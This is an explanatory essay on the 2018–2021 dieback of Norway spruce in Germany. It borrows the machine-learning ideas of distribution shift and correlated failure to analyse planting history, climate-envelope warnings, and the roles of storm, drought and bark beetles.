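# The German spruce dieback of 2018–2021 as the failure of an optimized system when conditions changed

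## Norway spruce in Germany and the idea of distribution shift

Between 2018 and 2021, Norway spruce (*Picea abies*), the main timber tree of German forestry, died across large parts of the country's low mountain ranges. Storms threw or broke many trees, and four years of drought weakened many more. The spruce bark beetle (*Ips typographus*), which breeds under the bark, multiplied in the damaged trees until it could kill healthy ones too. *Tree species–specific forest canopy cover loss in Germany (2018–2024)*, by Wegler, Thonfeld and colleagues, uses satellite images to estimate canopy loss at 18.6% of the area that spruce had dominated, compared with about 1% for beech and for oak. These figures include planned felling as well as tree death. Foresters had planted much of Germany's spruce where it would not grow naturally, partly because it grows fast and sells well, and partly because little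 else would grow on the bare land they had to cover.

### The tree and its natural range

Norway spruce is a conifer of cool, wet places. Its natural range runs from Siberia through Scandinavia and the Baltic countries to the mountains of Central Europe (Honkaniemi, Rammer and Seidl, 2020, *Norway spruce at the trailing edge*). People also planted it far beyond that range in the Czech Republic, for which *Sap flow and growth response of Norway spruce* (Zavadilová, Szatniewska and colleagues, 2023) cites safe cultivation limits of a mean annual temperature below 6.5 °C and more than 700 mm of rain a year.

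Norway spruce has shallow roots, so storms can tip it over more easily and it runs short of water once the upper soil dries. In a drought, it closes the pores in its needles early. This protects the tissue that carries water up the trunk but cuts sugar production, so a long drought gradually reduces the tree's reserves. Zavadilová and colleagues observed this response in a Czech plantation at 440 m above sea level. During a heatwave in July 2015, sap flow fell almost to nothing, both in trees under normal rainfall and in trees under plastic roofs that had blocked about a quarter of the rain since 2007.

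German foresters call Norway spruce their *Brotbaum*, the tree that earns their bread. It is simple to manage, and its wood has many uses and sells easily, according to *Der Wald, seine Bäume und Sträucher*, a guide from SDW, a German forest conservation association. The trunks grow straight and fast. Unlike most trees, young spruce also tolerates the sun, wind and frost of open ground.

Kahle, Unseld and Spiecker (2005), in *Forest Ecosystems in a Changing Environment*, place the natural range of Norway spruce in this part of Europe in the Alps and a few enclaves on lower mountains, such as the Black Forest, the Harz, the Bavarian Forest and the Ore Mountains. The National Forest Inventory, a field survey repeated about every ten years, found spruce on 2.76 million of Germany's 10.89 million hectares of timber-growing land in 2012, or 25.4%. The share spruce would have without people is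 harder to determine. *Der Wald in Deutschland*, the report on that inventory by the federal agriculture ministry (BMEL), estimates that beech forest would naturally cover 75% of today's forest area and oak forest 17%. That leaves at most 8% for all other forest types, including spruce.

The comparison is a little rough because scattered spruces would also grow inside some beech forests, and because "natural vegetation" here is a reconstruction of the plant cover experts would expect on today's sites if people withdrew. Still, the gap looks too wide for these problems to explain. On the land where beech forest would naturally stand, the teams found spruce forest on 34% and beech forest on only 21%. Kahle and colleagues report a gap in the same direction for Baden-Württemberg, in the south-west, which had 626,000 hectares of spruce, while forest types naturally rich in spruce would cover about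 105,000.

A stand inside the range is not necessarily natural either. *The spruce and climate change* reports that almost 2,000 years of human use in the Bavarian Alps shifted the mixture of trees towards spruce and away from beech.

### How spruce spread

*Do bark beetle outbreaks amplify or dampen future bark beetle disturbances* reports that people in the Bavarian Forest expanded spruce cultivation as early as the sixteenth century, when manufacturing needed more wood, and again in the nineteenth, when commercial forestry emerged. Elsewhere in Germany, the main expansion came after long overuse of the forests for fuel, mining, iron and building timber had reduced forest cover to its lowest point in the early nineteenth century. Foresters then replanted wasteland and clearings, using spruce well outside its climatic range, a practice that *Greater accumulation of litter in spruce (Picea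 abies) compared to beech* traces across Central Europe. Spruce also replaced broadleaved forest on lowland sites.

A second wave of planting came after 1945. The war had destroyed forests, and reparations, rebuilding and bark beetle outbreaks led to more felling. In the 1950s and 1960s, German foresters had to replant more land than at any time since, and much of what they planted was spruce and pine. The effect was still visible in the 2012 inventory, in which conifers aged 41 to 60 covered 1.47 million hectares, a quarter of all conifer area and more than any other twenty-year age class.

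Spruce was planted in Germany both for profit and out of necessity. Some owners could have kept beech but replaced it with spruce because spruce would earn more. Other planting was an emergency response to large tracts of bare ground, and BMEL mostly describes the replanting of bare land this way. It says that few species could stand the conditions and that only spruce and pine seed was available in sufficient quantity, so there was hardly any alternative. BMEL's *Der Wald in Deutschland* on the following inventory, that of 2022, even treats the uneven ages and limited mix of species in the post-war forests as unavoidable.

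That judgement should be treated with some caution because it comes from the ministry responsible for forest policy. BMEL also lists fast growth and sought-after wood among the reasons for planting the two conifers, so yield played some part even on bare land. An emergency explains only the planting, since owners chose separately how to manage the stands over the next sixty years. The inventory teams recorded species and age but not anyone's reasons, so it is impossible to tell from their data how many hectares were planted for each reason.

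### Distribution shift

In statistics and machine learning, *distribution shift* means a difference between the conditions under which a system was fitted or chosen and those under which it must work. Forestry is a clear example because foresters have to live with a choice of species for decades. A forester in 1900 chose a species for the climate he knew. The trees could still be standing in 2020, and his successors could change the species only by felling or by slow underplanting. Most German spruce was younger than that (its average age in the 2022 inventory was 73 years), but a tree planted around 1950 also started growing in a cooler climate.

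At the Czech plantation, the mean temperature rose from 7.2 °C in 1961–1990 to 7.9 °C in 1981–2010, while annual rainfall barely changed, from 711 to 702 mm. In 2015, the mean temperature was 9.5 °C and only 521 mm of rain fell. The site had been too warm for safe cultivation from the start, by the limit given above, and in 2015 it was much further above it.

Let V(s, w) be the value that a stand of species s produces under weather w. The forester chooses the species with the highest average V over the weather he expects. If the climate warms, w comes from a different distribution, but V stays the same. If people start to want something else from the forest, V changes, and the best choice of species may change even if the weather does not.

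Both happened in Germany. For the early foresters, sustainability meant a lasting supply of wood. The ministry now also counts groundwater, soil, biodiversity and stored carbon, and on many sites broadleaved trees do more than conifers for the first three, in ordinary weather as well as in drought. The forest has since failed the newer standard on carbon too, as BMEL reports that its carbon stock fell by 41.5 million tonnes between 2017 and 2022. A planter in 1950 can't fairly be blamed for missing a target that nobody had set, but a spruce stand that dies decades before its planned harvest is a failure by the old timber standard as well.

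The forester's rule also has a weakness, because it accounts only for the average. Kahle and colleagues analysed more than 3,000 spruces from a regular grid across Baden-Württemberg and sorted them by the forest that would naturally grow on each site. The natural spruce and fir sites lay at 873 m on average and received 580 mm of rain between May and September, compared with 424 m and 410 mm for the natural oak and hornbeam sites. Yet spruce was about equally productive everywhere, with medians between 10.2 and 11.7 cubic metres of wood per hectare and year. From 1922 to 1983, however, annual ring width varied more outside the natural range. Dry summers reduced growth more, and wet summers increased it more, on the oak and hornbeam sites than in the mountains.

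A forester who judged by average yield would have found nothing wrong with the lowland sites. The ring data come from trees that were alive when researchers sampled them, so they show sensitivity to drought but cannot by themselves show how many trees a worse drought would kill.

A small change in the extremes does the most damage to survival, because a stand must get through every year until harvest. If the chance of a year that kills the stand is one in a thousand, the stand has about a 90% chance of reaching the age of 100. If that yearly chance rises to one in a hundred, the figure falls to about 37%. It would be hard to tell the two cases apart from a few decades of good harvests. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation treats years as independent, which drought years often are not.

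Spruce is not permanently safe even in its natural range, because that range also reflects a past climate. Models cited in *Phenotypic variation in 1,100 provenances of Picea abies* predict that spruce will retreat first towards its natural range and then further within it. A large enough shift in climate will therefore also affect stands that were never planted for profit.

### Robustness and correlated failure

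*Robustness* is the degree to which a system keeps performing when conditions depart from those it was designed for. A claim of robustness needs to specify both the conditions and the kind of performance. Spruce, for example, is robust to hard frost and to growing in clearings, but not to drought. Robustness also differs from resilience, which Honkaniemi and colleagues treat as a balance between damage and subsequent recovery. A forest that collapses but grows back quickly may be resilient without having been robust.

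*Correlated failure* is the failure of many units together because they share a weakness or infect one another. Imagine a forest of a hundred stands, each with a 5% chance of dying in a given decade. If the stands fail independently, about five will die each decade. If they all fail under the same conditions, none will die in most decades, but all of them will die in about one decade in twenty. The average loss and yield are the same in both cases, but the second forest is the one at risk of losing everything at once. Until that happens, its record will usually look better than the first forest's.

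Spruce forests have both sources of correlation. A regional drought reaches every shallow root system in the same summer, and beetles then carry the damage from tree to tree. In the computer model that Honkaniemi and colleagues used, a group of beetles flies up to 514 m and then searches for a host within about 30 m, so the neighboring trees matter a great deal. They simulated 190 years in a landscape of 9,183 hectares in eastern Austria, with five different shares of spruce and three ways of arranging it. Spruce held up best when scattered through mixed stands, and the arrangement generally mattered more than the amount. This is a simulation of one warm lowland area, but it suggests that spruce's 25.4% share is a weaker measure of the danger than one might think.

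Not all German spruce grew in strict monocultures, meaning stands made up almost wholly of one species. BMEL counted 71% of spruce forest in 2012 as mixed, but a forest needed only a tenth of its area to be taken up by trees of a second genus, and that genus could be another conifer.

### The claim under test

The claim that the dieback was the failure of an optimized system has three parts: people optimized the forest for yield, this made it fragile, and the fragility stayed hidden until conditions changed. Each part could be wrong while the others hold.

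No single planner designed Germany's forest. Almost half of it is private, and BMEL puts the number of private owners at about 1.8 million. The forest could still have been optimized, because owners who face the same timber prices and get the same advice can make the same choices. Emergency planting is a more serious objection to calling it optimized. To the extent that foresters used spruce because they had nothing else to plant, the forest of 2018 resulted from constraint rather than optimization.

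Even if foresters planted spruce for its yield, the pursuit of yield may not have caused the fragility. Spruce tolerates drought poorly wherever it grows, and this alone might account for much of the contrast with beech and oak. The pursuit of yield is to blame only if the choices that raised yield, such as planting on warm lowland sites and in pure stands of one age, also raised losses beyond what spruce would have suffered anyway. Highly optimized tolerance, a theory of how tuning a system to expected disturbances can expose it to unexpected ones, could explain why they did.

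Calling the fragility hidden can mean that nobody could have known about it, or that people knew but good harvests gave them little reason to act. The first meaning already looks doubtful. Kahle and colleagues published their tree-ring comparison in 2005, and SDW, in a guide that still gives spruce almost 30% of the forest area, estimates the recurrent damage from storms and beetles at over a third of sustainable growth. Whether the second meaning fits depends on what information foresters had before 2018 and what they did about it.

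## Rising yields and recorded warnings, 1990 to 2017

### Faster growth

Before 2018, a forester who looked only at growth had good reason to trust spruce. The longest record comes from experimental plots that researchers began to lay out around 1872 and have since measured 10 to 20 times. Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014), in *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, analysed 36 spruce plots and 22 beech plots, all single-species stands of one age, thinned moderately or not at all. They estimated how stands of the same age would grow under the conditions of 1960 and of 2000. At 75 years, roughly the age of harvest, a spruce stand in 2000 added about 10% more wood per hectare each year than one in 1960, and a beech stand added 30% more. A 60-year-old spruce stand could hold 810 cubic metres of wood per hectare instead of 760, and its trees reached a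 given thickness sooner, in some cases by more than ten years.

Foresters plan with yield tables, which list how much wood a stand should hold and add at each age. After 1960, growth and stocks on the plots were 50 to 100% above the range of these tables, so foresters who compared their own stands with the tables may well have found their trees doing far better than expected.

The 2012 national inventory also found a large stock of wood and fast growth. The forest's carbon stock fell after 2017 for the first time on record, according to *Einordnung wichtiger Ergebnisse der Bundeswaldinventur 2022 in Bezug auf waldpolitische Handlungsfelder* (Bauhus, Dieter and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the scientific board that advises the agriculture ministry on forest policy.

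The experimental plots could not have shown the risk from storms or beetles, however, because the researchers left out plots damaged by either. Pretzsch and colleagues found no significant change in the death rate of spruce, but that result comes from the same selected plots.

Pretzsch and colleagues also ran a computer model of tree physiology. When they changed only the climate, from that of 1901–1930 to that of 1981–2010, the simulated stands held less wood, and spruce lost the most. The modern stands outgrew the old ones only when the model also included the increases in carbon dioxide and nitrogen deposition. Carbon dioxide had risen from 295 parts per million in 1900 to about 390 in 2010, and nitrogen deposition had more than tripled. If the model is right, the fertilizing effect of both was hiding harm that the climate was already doing to spruce. The evidence is not entirely consistent,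 since Pretzsch and colleagues still attribute much of the faster growth to warmth and longer growing seasons. The causes remain uncertain, according to a later paper, *Growth and Assemblage Dynamics of Temperate Forest Tree Species Match Physiological Resilience*.

Whether faster growth made the forest riskier depended on how owners responded. Pretzsch and colleagues point out that owners could harvest earlier, which would shorten the time in which a storm or beetles could strike, or let larger stocks build up. Older spruce forest, which is more prone to damage, increased in southern Germany between 2012 and 2022, according to slides by the advisory board's chairman, Bauhus, in *Einordnung wichtiger Ergebnisse der Bundeswaldinventur 2022 in Bezug zu waldpolitischen Handlungsfeldern*. Many owners there therefore seem to have let their stands age.

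### Storms, drought and beetles

The warnings date from the same decades. Severe storms hit German forests in 1990, December 1999 and January 2007. The windthrow of the 1990s was still affecting the forest thirty years later. Birch, one of the first trees to grow on open ground, lost 4% of its area between 2012 and 2022. Bauhus and colleagues think this was probably because other trees were replacing the young woods that had grown on land cleared by the 1990s storms.

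The storms also left the beetles plenty of fallen trunks to breed in. The danger extended well beyond Germany. Honkaniemi and colleagues cite an estimate that Europe has 5.7 to 7.3 million hectares of pure spruce forest at the edge of or outside the tree's natural range.

The major drought of this period came in 2003. Pretzsch and colleagues rank it with the 1976 drought as the most severe in Europe's recent climate history. Both droughts were short and growth recovered immediately afterwards, but they warn that longer droughts might set trees back for much longer. They also report that summer rainfall in Germany fell by 16% over the second half of the twentieth century.

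Bark beetles multiplied after 2003. By 2006, foresters in Middle Franconia, in northern Bavaria, had a sixty-page guide to treating the areas beetles had attacked. In *Die Anfälligkeit der Wälder Deutschlands gegenüber dem Klimawandel*, Kölling and Zimmermann (2007) called the recent outbreaks the first signs of what a warmer climate would bring. They explained that more frequent droughts could both weaken the trees and strengthen the pests, and they doubted that many newly planted trees would reach their planned harvest age. Their warning reads like a description of what began eleven years later, in 2018.

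Spruce, which is shallow-rooted and the beetle's main host, suffered more than its share of these losses. It had the most trouble on warm sites. By 2007, foresters in some parts of Bavaria could keep spruce only with considerable effort, and the warmest districts had almost no spruce. *Von der »Kleinen Eiszeit« zur »Großen Heißzeit«* (Kölling, Zimmermann and Borchert 2009) also reports a higher risk for spruce in regions where the climate no longer matched that of its natural range.

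Graßl, a climate scientist who chaired the Bavarian government's climate advisory council, held forestry partly responsible. He said foresters crowd trees of one age together, protect them from competing species and fell them young, and he gave lowland spruce as an example. He thought that even before the climate began to change, managed forests lacked the conditions in which trees often grow old.

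Criticism of spruce growing was much older. Kölling and colleagues trace the first description of its rising risk to Rebel in 1924. Scientists attributed the separate dieback scare of the 1980s to air pollution. Its predictions seemed to fail, which later made some foresters slower to believe warnings about the climate.

### Climate envelopes

Warnings about spruce became more precise in 2007, when Kölling and Zimmermann of Bavaria's forest research institute calculated how much of Germany would still suit each of 16 tree species by the end of the century. They used each species' *climate envelope*, the range of climates in which it grows naturally.

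To find the envelope, they laid a map of Europe's natural vegetation over maps of mean annual temperature and yearly rainfall for 1950–2000. For each place where spruce would grow naturally, they plotted temperature, rounded to the nearest degree, against rainfall, rounded to the nearest 50 mm. They then dropped the rarest 5% of these combinations, and the rest formed the envelope.

They then plotted Germany's 10.5 million hectares of forest on the same chart. The overlap between Germany and a species is the share of this forest whose combination of temperature and rainfall falls inside the species' envelope. They recalculated the overlap using the climate that a regional model projected for each site in 2071–2100, and measured the species' vulnerability by the change in overlap.

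The method assumes, as Kölling (2007) states in *Klimahüllen für 27 Waldbaumarten*, that growing a tree carries little risk mainly where the climate resembles that of its natural range. The projection was mild, with average warming of 1.8 °C by 2100. The table gives some of Kölling and Zimmermann's results as percentages of Germany's forest area. Rounding can make the net figures differ slightly from the sums.

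| Species | Change in cold regions | Change in warm regions | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway spruce | +3 | −69 | −65 |
| Scots pine | +14 | −52 | −38 |
| Silver fir | 0 | −36 | −36 |
| Beech | +1 | −14 | −13 |
| Sessile oak | +4 | −2 | +2 |
| Pedunculate oak | +8 | 0 | +8 |

Spruce lost more than any of the other 15 species. The 65% is a share of all forest land, whatever grows on it now, so it is not a forecast that 65% of Germany's spruces would die.

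Spruce can lose a net 65% of the area only if its envelope covered at least that much to begin with. By this measure, most German forest land still had a suitable climate for spruce in the late twentieth century, although the tree's natural range covered only a small part of it. One reason for the difference is that spruce also grows naturally in the cold, fairly dry forests of northern Europe, and that part of its envelope overlaps with the German climate. Another is that beech can keep spruce out of places where spruce could grow by itself.

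The calculation describes the change up to the last thirty years of the century and leaves out dry summers and beetles, so an owner who looked only at it could have concluded that the danger was many decades away. Kölling and Zimmermann discussed both risks in their text, which proved more accurate about the timing than the calculation.

Two years later, Kölling and colleagues applied the same chart to Germany's past climate. The average climate of 1801–1900 fell well inside the spruce envelope, while that of 1961–1990, with a mean temperature of 8.2 °C, was closer to its edge. (They had no separate rainfall figure for the earlier period and used the later one, so only the temperature differs.) Spruce had begun to spread widely in the eighteenth century, during the Little Ice Age, a cold period that lasted until late in the nineteenth. On this account, conditions began to change around 1900,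 and the foresters who made spruce Germany's main timber tree had come to know it in an unusually favourable climate. Kölling and colleagues' rule for choosing spruce was "Im Zweifelsfall nein" (if in doubt, no), and they concluded that foresters should never again push any species to the limit of what it tolerates.

### Objections to the envelopes

Other forest scientists soon objected. In 2008, Bolte, Ibisch, Menzel and Rothe published a critique whose title means "What climate envelopes keep from us". Petercord (2025), in *Wohin verschiebt sich das Klima?*, lists its six questions. Do annual averages of temperature and rainfall really decide where a species grows? Does a tree's place in the natural forest determine how healthy it will be in a new climate? Is the natural range in balance with the climate, and does it have a clear edge? Can one ignore trees on sites with an extreme climate?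 Can one apply an envelope to the future? And do we know what the future climate will be?

The envelope is too narrow and the forecast too pessimistic if competition from beech, rather than heat, keeps spruce out of the lowlands, or if trees at the extremes of the range have adapted in ways that the 95% cut-off hides. But using averages can make the forecast too optimistic, because a site's mean temperature and yearly rainfall can stay inside the envelope even when a single summer kills the stand.

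Kölling later discussed such points with Ammer and with Bolte himself in *Diskussionspapier zur Aussagekraft der Klimahüllen*. One objection concerns local adaptation. Beeches in the Harz that are used to 900 mm of rain a year may struggle in a year with 600 mm, even though beeches elsewhere live with that amount. The reply is that an envelope estimates what the species can tolerate, not what the trees now growing on a site can. This defends the method but makes it less useful to an owner, who has to worry about the trees he already has.

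On extremes, the three scientists accepted in their reply in the discussion paper that a severe winter can kill whole populations, but said that the real task is to find the right averages over the right periods. They also called for climate figures to be linked to physical limits, such as the degree of water shortage at which the water columns in a tree's wood break. They ended by comparing envelopes to a rough check of the engine in a car inspection. Tyres matter, but the inspector first needs to know whether the engine still runs.

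The objections leave the order of the other trees open to argument, but only a very large error would make spruce look safe. Kölling and Zimmermann calculated two results for Douglas fir, an American conifer. It lost 12% of the German forest area when they used the whole home range of the coastal form, and gained 27% when they used only the districts from which Germany may import seed. That choice seems fairly technical, yet it moved the result by 39 percentage points, which is a reason to be wary of small differences in the table. But if spruce's loss were overstated by the same amount, it would still be 26%, just above the 25% at which Kölling and Zimmermann called a species highly vulnerable.

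Petercord, who works on forestry under climate change, calls the envelopes a brilliant idea and credits them with shocking German foresters into seeing that their forests would change. But he thinks they are of limited use for judging which trees will suit a site, and that the debate they started focused too much on the choice of species and too little on how foresters mix, regenerate and tend their stands. In his view, talking about average climate also makes the problem seem harmless, when the real danger is the weather.

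### Slow conversion before 2018

German foresters had started adding broadleaved trees to pure spruce stands well before anyone drew a climate envelope for spruce. Kölling and colleagues date these efforts to about the 1970s, and Lower Saxony adopted a programme for its state forests in 1991. Foresters wanted more stable forests and did not want all their income to depend on one species. Climate change had little to do with the early efforts. The foresters' reasons were good even under the old climate, yet the results were modest.

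Records from Bavaria show how modest the conversion of spruce forests was. Spruce covered 996,200 hectares there in 1900 and 1,063,599 in 2002, and it still made up 44% of the forest in 2009. Between 1971 and 1987, when conversion was supposedly under way, the spruce area grew by almost 10%. It then shrank by about 68,000 hectares by 2002, or about 4,500 a year. The figures come from different surveys, so differences in method may explain part of each change, and the surveys may miss young broadleaves growing under old spruces. Storm losses may also account for some of the decline after 1987.

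Slow tree growth explains part of this. If an owner harvests spruce at 100 years and the stands are evenly spread in age, only 1% of the area comes up for replacement each year, which in Bavaria would have been about 11,000 hectares. Felling earlier means giving up growth, and planting under the old trees takes decades to show results. Kölling and Zimmermann add that foresters can't improve their choices by trial and error when each trial lasts a century. But rotation length is only part of the explanation, because a net decline of 4,500 hectares is well under half of what owners could have replaced without felling early.

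Revenue helps explain why owners kept growing conifers. According to Bauhus, spruce, fir and Douglas fir together covered 35 to 40% of the area of forest enterprises between 2003 and 2011 but brought in 60 to 65% of their revenue. Per hectare, they brought in between two and three and a half times as much as other trees. These figures don't account for costs or the risk of losing the stand, but revenue was what owners saw in their accounts. The wood industry had also adapted to conifers. According to Bauhus and colleagues, they make up more than 90% of the wood that German industry processes, so an owner who planted beech was growing wood for a much smaller market.

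Spruce also tends to replace itself if nobody intervenes. Bauhus reports that about half of the young growth under old spruce in the 2022 inventory was spruce. Deer make this worse because they prefer to eat young broadleaves and firs. An owner who wants those trees often has to pay for fences or persuade hunters to shoot more deer. Bauhus found that browsing damage had decreased only slightly.

Finally, nobody could be certain what to plant instead. Bolte, Wellbrock and Dunger (2011) warned that expensive conversion makes sense only if the new species are better adapted. This advice was sensible, but it also gave cautious owners a defensible reason to wait. Petercord cites a later estimate that Germany converts 22,000 hectares a year but would need to convert 95,000 a year up to 2050.

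### In what sense the fragility was hidden

Specialists knew that spruce was in danger, and by 2008 they were also telling people outside their field. The forest research institute of Baden-Württemberg (FVA 2008) told the public to expect rising temperatures, less rain in the growing season, more storms and droughts, and more pests. It warned that these changes would gravely affect the state's 1.36 million hectares of forest and some 230,000 forest owners. Its Bavarian counterpart, LWF, published a volume on spruce forests under climate change that included provisional risk maps for planning and a chapter on the tree's economic future.

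They did not know when the losses would come. Their best-known calculation concerned the end of the century, and FVA admitted that much of the information needed for policy decisions was still missing. Some critics in the forestry press denied that anyone had shown spruce to be more vulnerable than beech. A forester could not have found a reliable date for the losses or a reliable probability for his own stand.

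The yield figures hid the danger, and would have done so even if every measurement had been correct, because they described the growth of stands that had survived. Trees grew faster each decade until drought and beetles killed them, so there was no gradual decline in yield to prompt a change of course. The useful signals were in storm damage, beetle counts and the sensitivity of tree rings to dry summers.

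How much owners knew is less clear. At least some public owners had heard the warning. In October 2008 the mayor of Baden-Baden opened a congress on forests and climate with the hope that a range of tree species would protect his town's forest against an uncertain future (FVA, *Wald & Klima*, 2008). Most private owners may not have followed the debate as closely, since many have only a small forest and don't depend on it for income.

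But an owner who had read all the warnings could still have kept his spruce, because converting a stand early would certainly reduce his income, while the danger in any single year looked small. He could agree that spruce had no long-term future on his land and still decide each year to wait another year. That reasoning works only if losses arrive slowly enough for him to react and his neighbours are not all trying to sell damaged spruce in the same year.

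## How storm, drought and bark beetles killed the trees, 2018 to 2021

From 2018 the losses came too fast for owners to wait another year. Storm Kolle in August 2017 and storm Friederike in January 2018 had felled many spruces, and bark beetles could breed in the trunks that spring. A drought began the same year and lasted through 2020. It weakened the standing trees while the warmth helped the beetles develop faster, and they began to kill spruces that would normally have resisted them. Foresters tried to fell the infested trees before the next brood could fly, but they ran short of crews, transport and storage, and the price of spruce timber collapsed. The beetles were still killing trees in 2021.

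### Fallen trunks

In most years, a shortage of food keeps the spruce bark beetle rare. Giupponi, Panza and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ecology, Floristic–Vegetational Features, and Future Perspectives of Spruce Forests* that when beetles are few, they breed only in dying or badly weakened trees, because healthy trees repel them with resin. When a storm or drought leaves many trees dying or badly weakened at once, the number of beetles can explode, and for up to ten years they attack healthy trees too.

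Beetles breed well in a fallen spruce because its inner bark is still fresh enough to feed a brood, but the tree, with its roots torn out or its stem broken, can no longer sustain its flow of resin. The beetles multiply in these trunks and then spread into the surrounding forest, where they often kill more trees than the storm did, according to Das, Baldo and colleagues (2025) in *The increasing role of drought as an inciting factor of bark beetle*. These outbreaks used to fade after several years, as suitable trees ran out, beetles competed with one another, their enemies multiplied and the surviving trees strengthened their defences.

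The timing of the two storms probably helped the beetles. In a 2013 Austrian experiment, the beetles had almost stopped attacking trees by late August, so much of the wood that Kolle blew down may still have been unused when they flew again the following spring. By then Friederike had blown down more. Das and colleagues note that removing storm-felled trees can strongly dampen an outbreak. But after two storms in five months, owners had a lot of wood to remove before the spring flight.

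### Three dry years

Rakovec, Samaniego and colleagues (2022) reconstructed European droughts back to 1766 in *The 2018–2020 Multi‐Year Drought Sets a New Benchmark in Europe*. The drought of 2018 to 2020 affected about a third of Europe's land, more than any other drought in those 250 years, and its centres included Germany, France and the Czech Republic, according to *New drought benchmark reached in Europe between 2018 and 2020* (2022), a press report on the study.

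The area of a drought shows how many stands were dry in the same years, though not how dry any one stand became. The number of dry stands matters more here because the failure spread across whole regions.

The length of the drought mattered as well. Spruce can survive a single very dry summer. On the Czech plantation where sap flow almost stopped in July 2015, the soil under normal rainfall was too dry for most plants to draw water from it on 51 days that season. Yet the trees grew again in 2016, when more rain fell, and Zavadilová and colleagues found no difference in recovery between trees in the open and trees under partial roofs. Those trees were only about 30 years old, and the beetles usually choose trees older than 60, so the plantation shows the effect of drought without a beetle attack. In Germany, two more dry years followed 2018. Das and colleagues cite evidence of lasting effects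 in the years that followed, which suggests that many trees could not fully recover and became more vulnerable to beetles.

The storms probably gave the German outbreak an early start, but the drought could have set off a large one without them. The two came so close together in Germany that it is hard to separate their effects. However, outbreaks also began after 2018 in places without storm damage, in lowland and mountain forests from France to Sweden, and the deaths clustered where the soil and air were unusually dry.

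In the main computer models of these forests before 2018, drought could make a bark beetle outbreak worse, but only a storm could start a large one. Forecasts from these models would therefore have missed large outbreaks that began with drought alone, even though Kölling and Zimmermann had described in 2007 how drought could weaken the trees and strengthen the pests.

Das and colleagues added the missing trigger to one such model, iLand, which simulates individual trees across a landscape. In its older form, a hectare without storm damage had a yearly chance of 0.000685 of a new infestation. This figure assumes that outbreaks of 4 hectares on average return to the same place every 365 years, since 1/(365 × 4) is 0.000685. The new version raises that chance with the *vapour pressure deficit*, which measures how strongly the air draws water out of leaves. Leaving aside the random variation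 that they added to the parameters, the yearly chance is roughly

p = 0.3 / (1 + e^(−80(x − 0.84))),

where x combines the average deficit for June and July of this year, in kilopascals, with last year's, at weights of 70% and 30%. The upper limit of 0.3 treats a drought-stressed stand as being as easy to infest as fallen trees.

If the deficit is 0.65 in an ordinary year and 0.90 in a dry one (both values are invented), x is 0.825 in the first dry year and the chance of infestation is about 7%. If the next year is just as dry, x rises to 0.90 and the chance of infestation to almost 30%, about four times as high as in the first.

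This illustrates the effect of a long drought but does not prove it. Das and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.84 by comparing simulations with records of beetle damage in a 41,000-hectare landscape from 2000 to 2021, so the outbreak the model was meant to reproduce also helped determine the threshold. They chose the steepness of 80 arbitrarily because its value made little difference to the simulated outbreaks, and they included the previous year partly because the model behaved unrealistically without it.

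### What drought does to a tree's defences

When a beetle bores into a healthy spruce, it cuts through small canals full of resin. The resin flows into the hole and can trap and poison the beetle. The tree needs enough water to keep the resin under pressure and enough carbon to make *terpenes*, the main components of resin. Drought threatens both, because the shallow roots run out of water and the tree makes less sugar once it closes its pores.

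A tree short of water stops growing, and can use the sugar it would have put into new wood for other purposes, such as making resin. Netherer, Kandasamy and colleagues (2021) conclude in their review, *Interactions among Norway spruce, the bark beetle Ips typographus*, that conifers tend to keep up their defences in a moderate drought, or even strengthen them. Severe drought can eventually weaken those defences. It is therefore difficult to tell from rainfall alone how vulnerable a spruce is.

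Two experiments in the Rosalia Mountains of eastern Austria tested this on full-grown trees. *Do water-limiting conditions predispose Norway spruce to bark beetle attack?* (Netherer, Matthews and colleagues, 2014) reports on work in a stand about 90 years old, 700 m above sea level. In June 2012 the researchers built roofs under the tree crowns, covering two plots fully and two over half their area, and left two plots open. They studied three trees on each plot, 18 in all.

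In 2013 the researchers fixed a wooden box to each trunk, 5 to 6 m above the ground, with its open side against the bark. On 11 occasions they released 20 beetles into each box and came back a day later. The beetles could bore into the bark, stay in the box or leave through an exit, so the experiment tested whether they accepted a tree and whether the tree could repel them.

The beetles made 92 attacks in all. On the open plots, the trees repelled 23 of 36 attacks, so 36% succeeded. On the driest plots, which were under full roofs, 16 of 27 succeeded, or 59%. The difference was statistically significant over the whole season, but the numbers were small.

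Each tree's condition at the time seemed to matter more than which plot it was in. Summer 2013 was hot and dry, so the trees without roofs were short of water too. On 23 July they were the worst at repelling beetles, even though their resin was flowing well. Resin flow rises with temperature, so a spruce that is short of water can produce plenty of resin on a hot day and still fail to repel beetles.

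The most stressed trees had the fewest attacks. The beetles may be able to recognise trees that are too dry to be good food, though no one knows what they respond to. A severe drought could therefore protect some trees from this beetle for a while, but those trees may die from lack of water or attract other species of beetle.

The second experiment tested a milder but longer drought. In *Drought increases Norway spruce susceptibility to the Eurasian spruce bark beetle*, Netherer, Lehmanski and colleagues (2024) put an 8 by 8 m roof around each of ten trees in October 2018 and left ten others in the open. They used the same kind of box 18 times in 2019 and 2020. The local climate had already become harder for spruce. The average temperature at a nearby weather station rose from 6.5 °C in the 1990s, at the Czech limit for safe cultivation, to 9.8 °C in 2011–2020.

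Researchers measured drought stress by the water potential of twigs before dawn, a negative pressure that shows how hard the tree has to pull to draw water from the soil. The lowest value was −1.13 megapascals, but spruce loses half its capacity to carry water only at around −3.4. In the earlier experiment, some trees had reached −4.15.

By most measures, the mild drought did not weaken the trees' defences. Trees with and without roofs had similar resin flow and similar amounts of terpenes in their bark. The roofed trees had as much sugar and starch as the others, or slightly more. Only their growth clearly suffered, with narrower rings in 2020 and 2021. These results are evidence against the idea that a spruce short of water soon runs out of carbon for its defences, at least when the drought is mild.

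The beetles nevertheless turned to the dry trees as the drought went on. The roofed trees received about 34% of all attacks, successful or repelled, in 2019 and 56% in 2020. Among the roofed trees, those with weaker resin flow suffered more attacks (a correlation of −0.91), while among the others resin flow made no difference. Netherer and colleagues infer that a tree depends more on its resin the longer a drought lasts. Each group had only ten trees, so the exact strength of the link is uncertain.

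The trees kept dry under roofs were also more vulnerable to one of the fungi that beetles carry into the bark. The team infected all 20 trees with two of these fungi and measured the dead patches six weeks later. With *Grosmannia penicillata*, the patches averaged 217 mm long on the dry trees and 158 mm on the others. With the other fungus, the two groups hardly differed. Both fungi used up sugar and starch around the wound that the tree would have needed to make more defensive chemicals.

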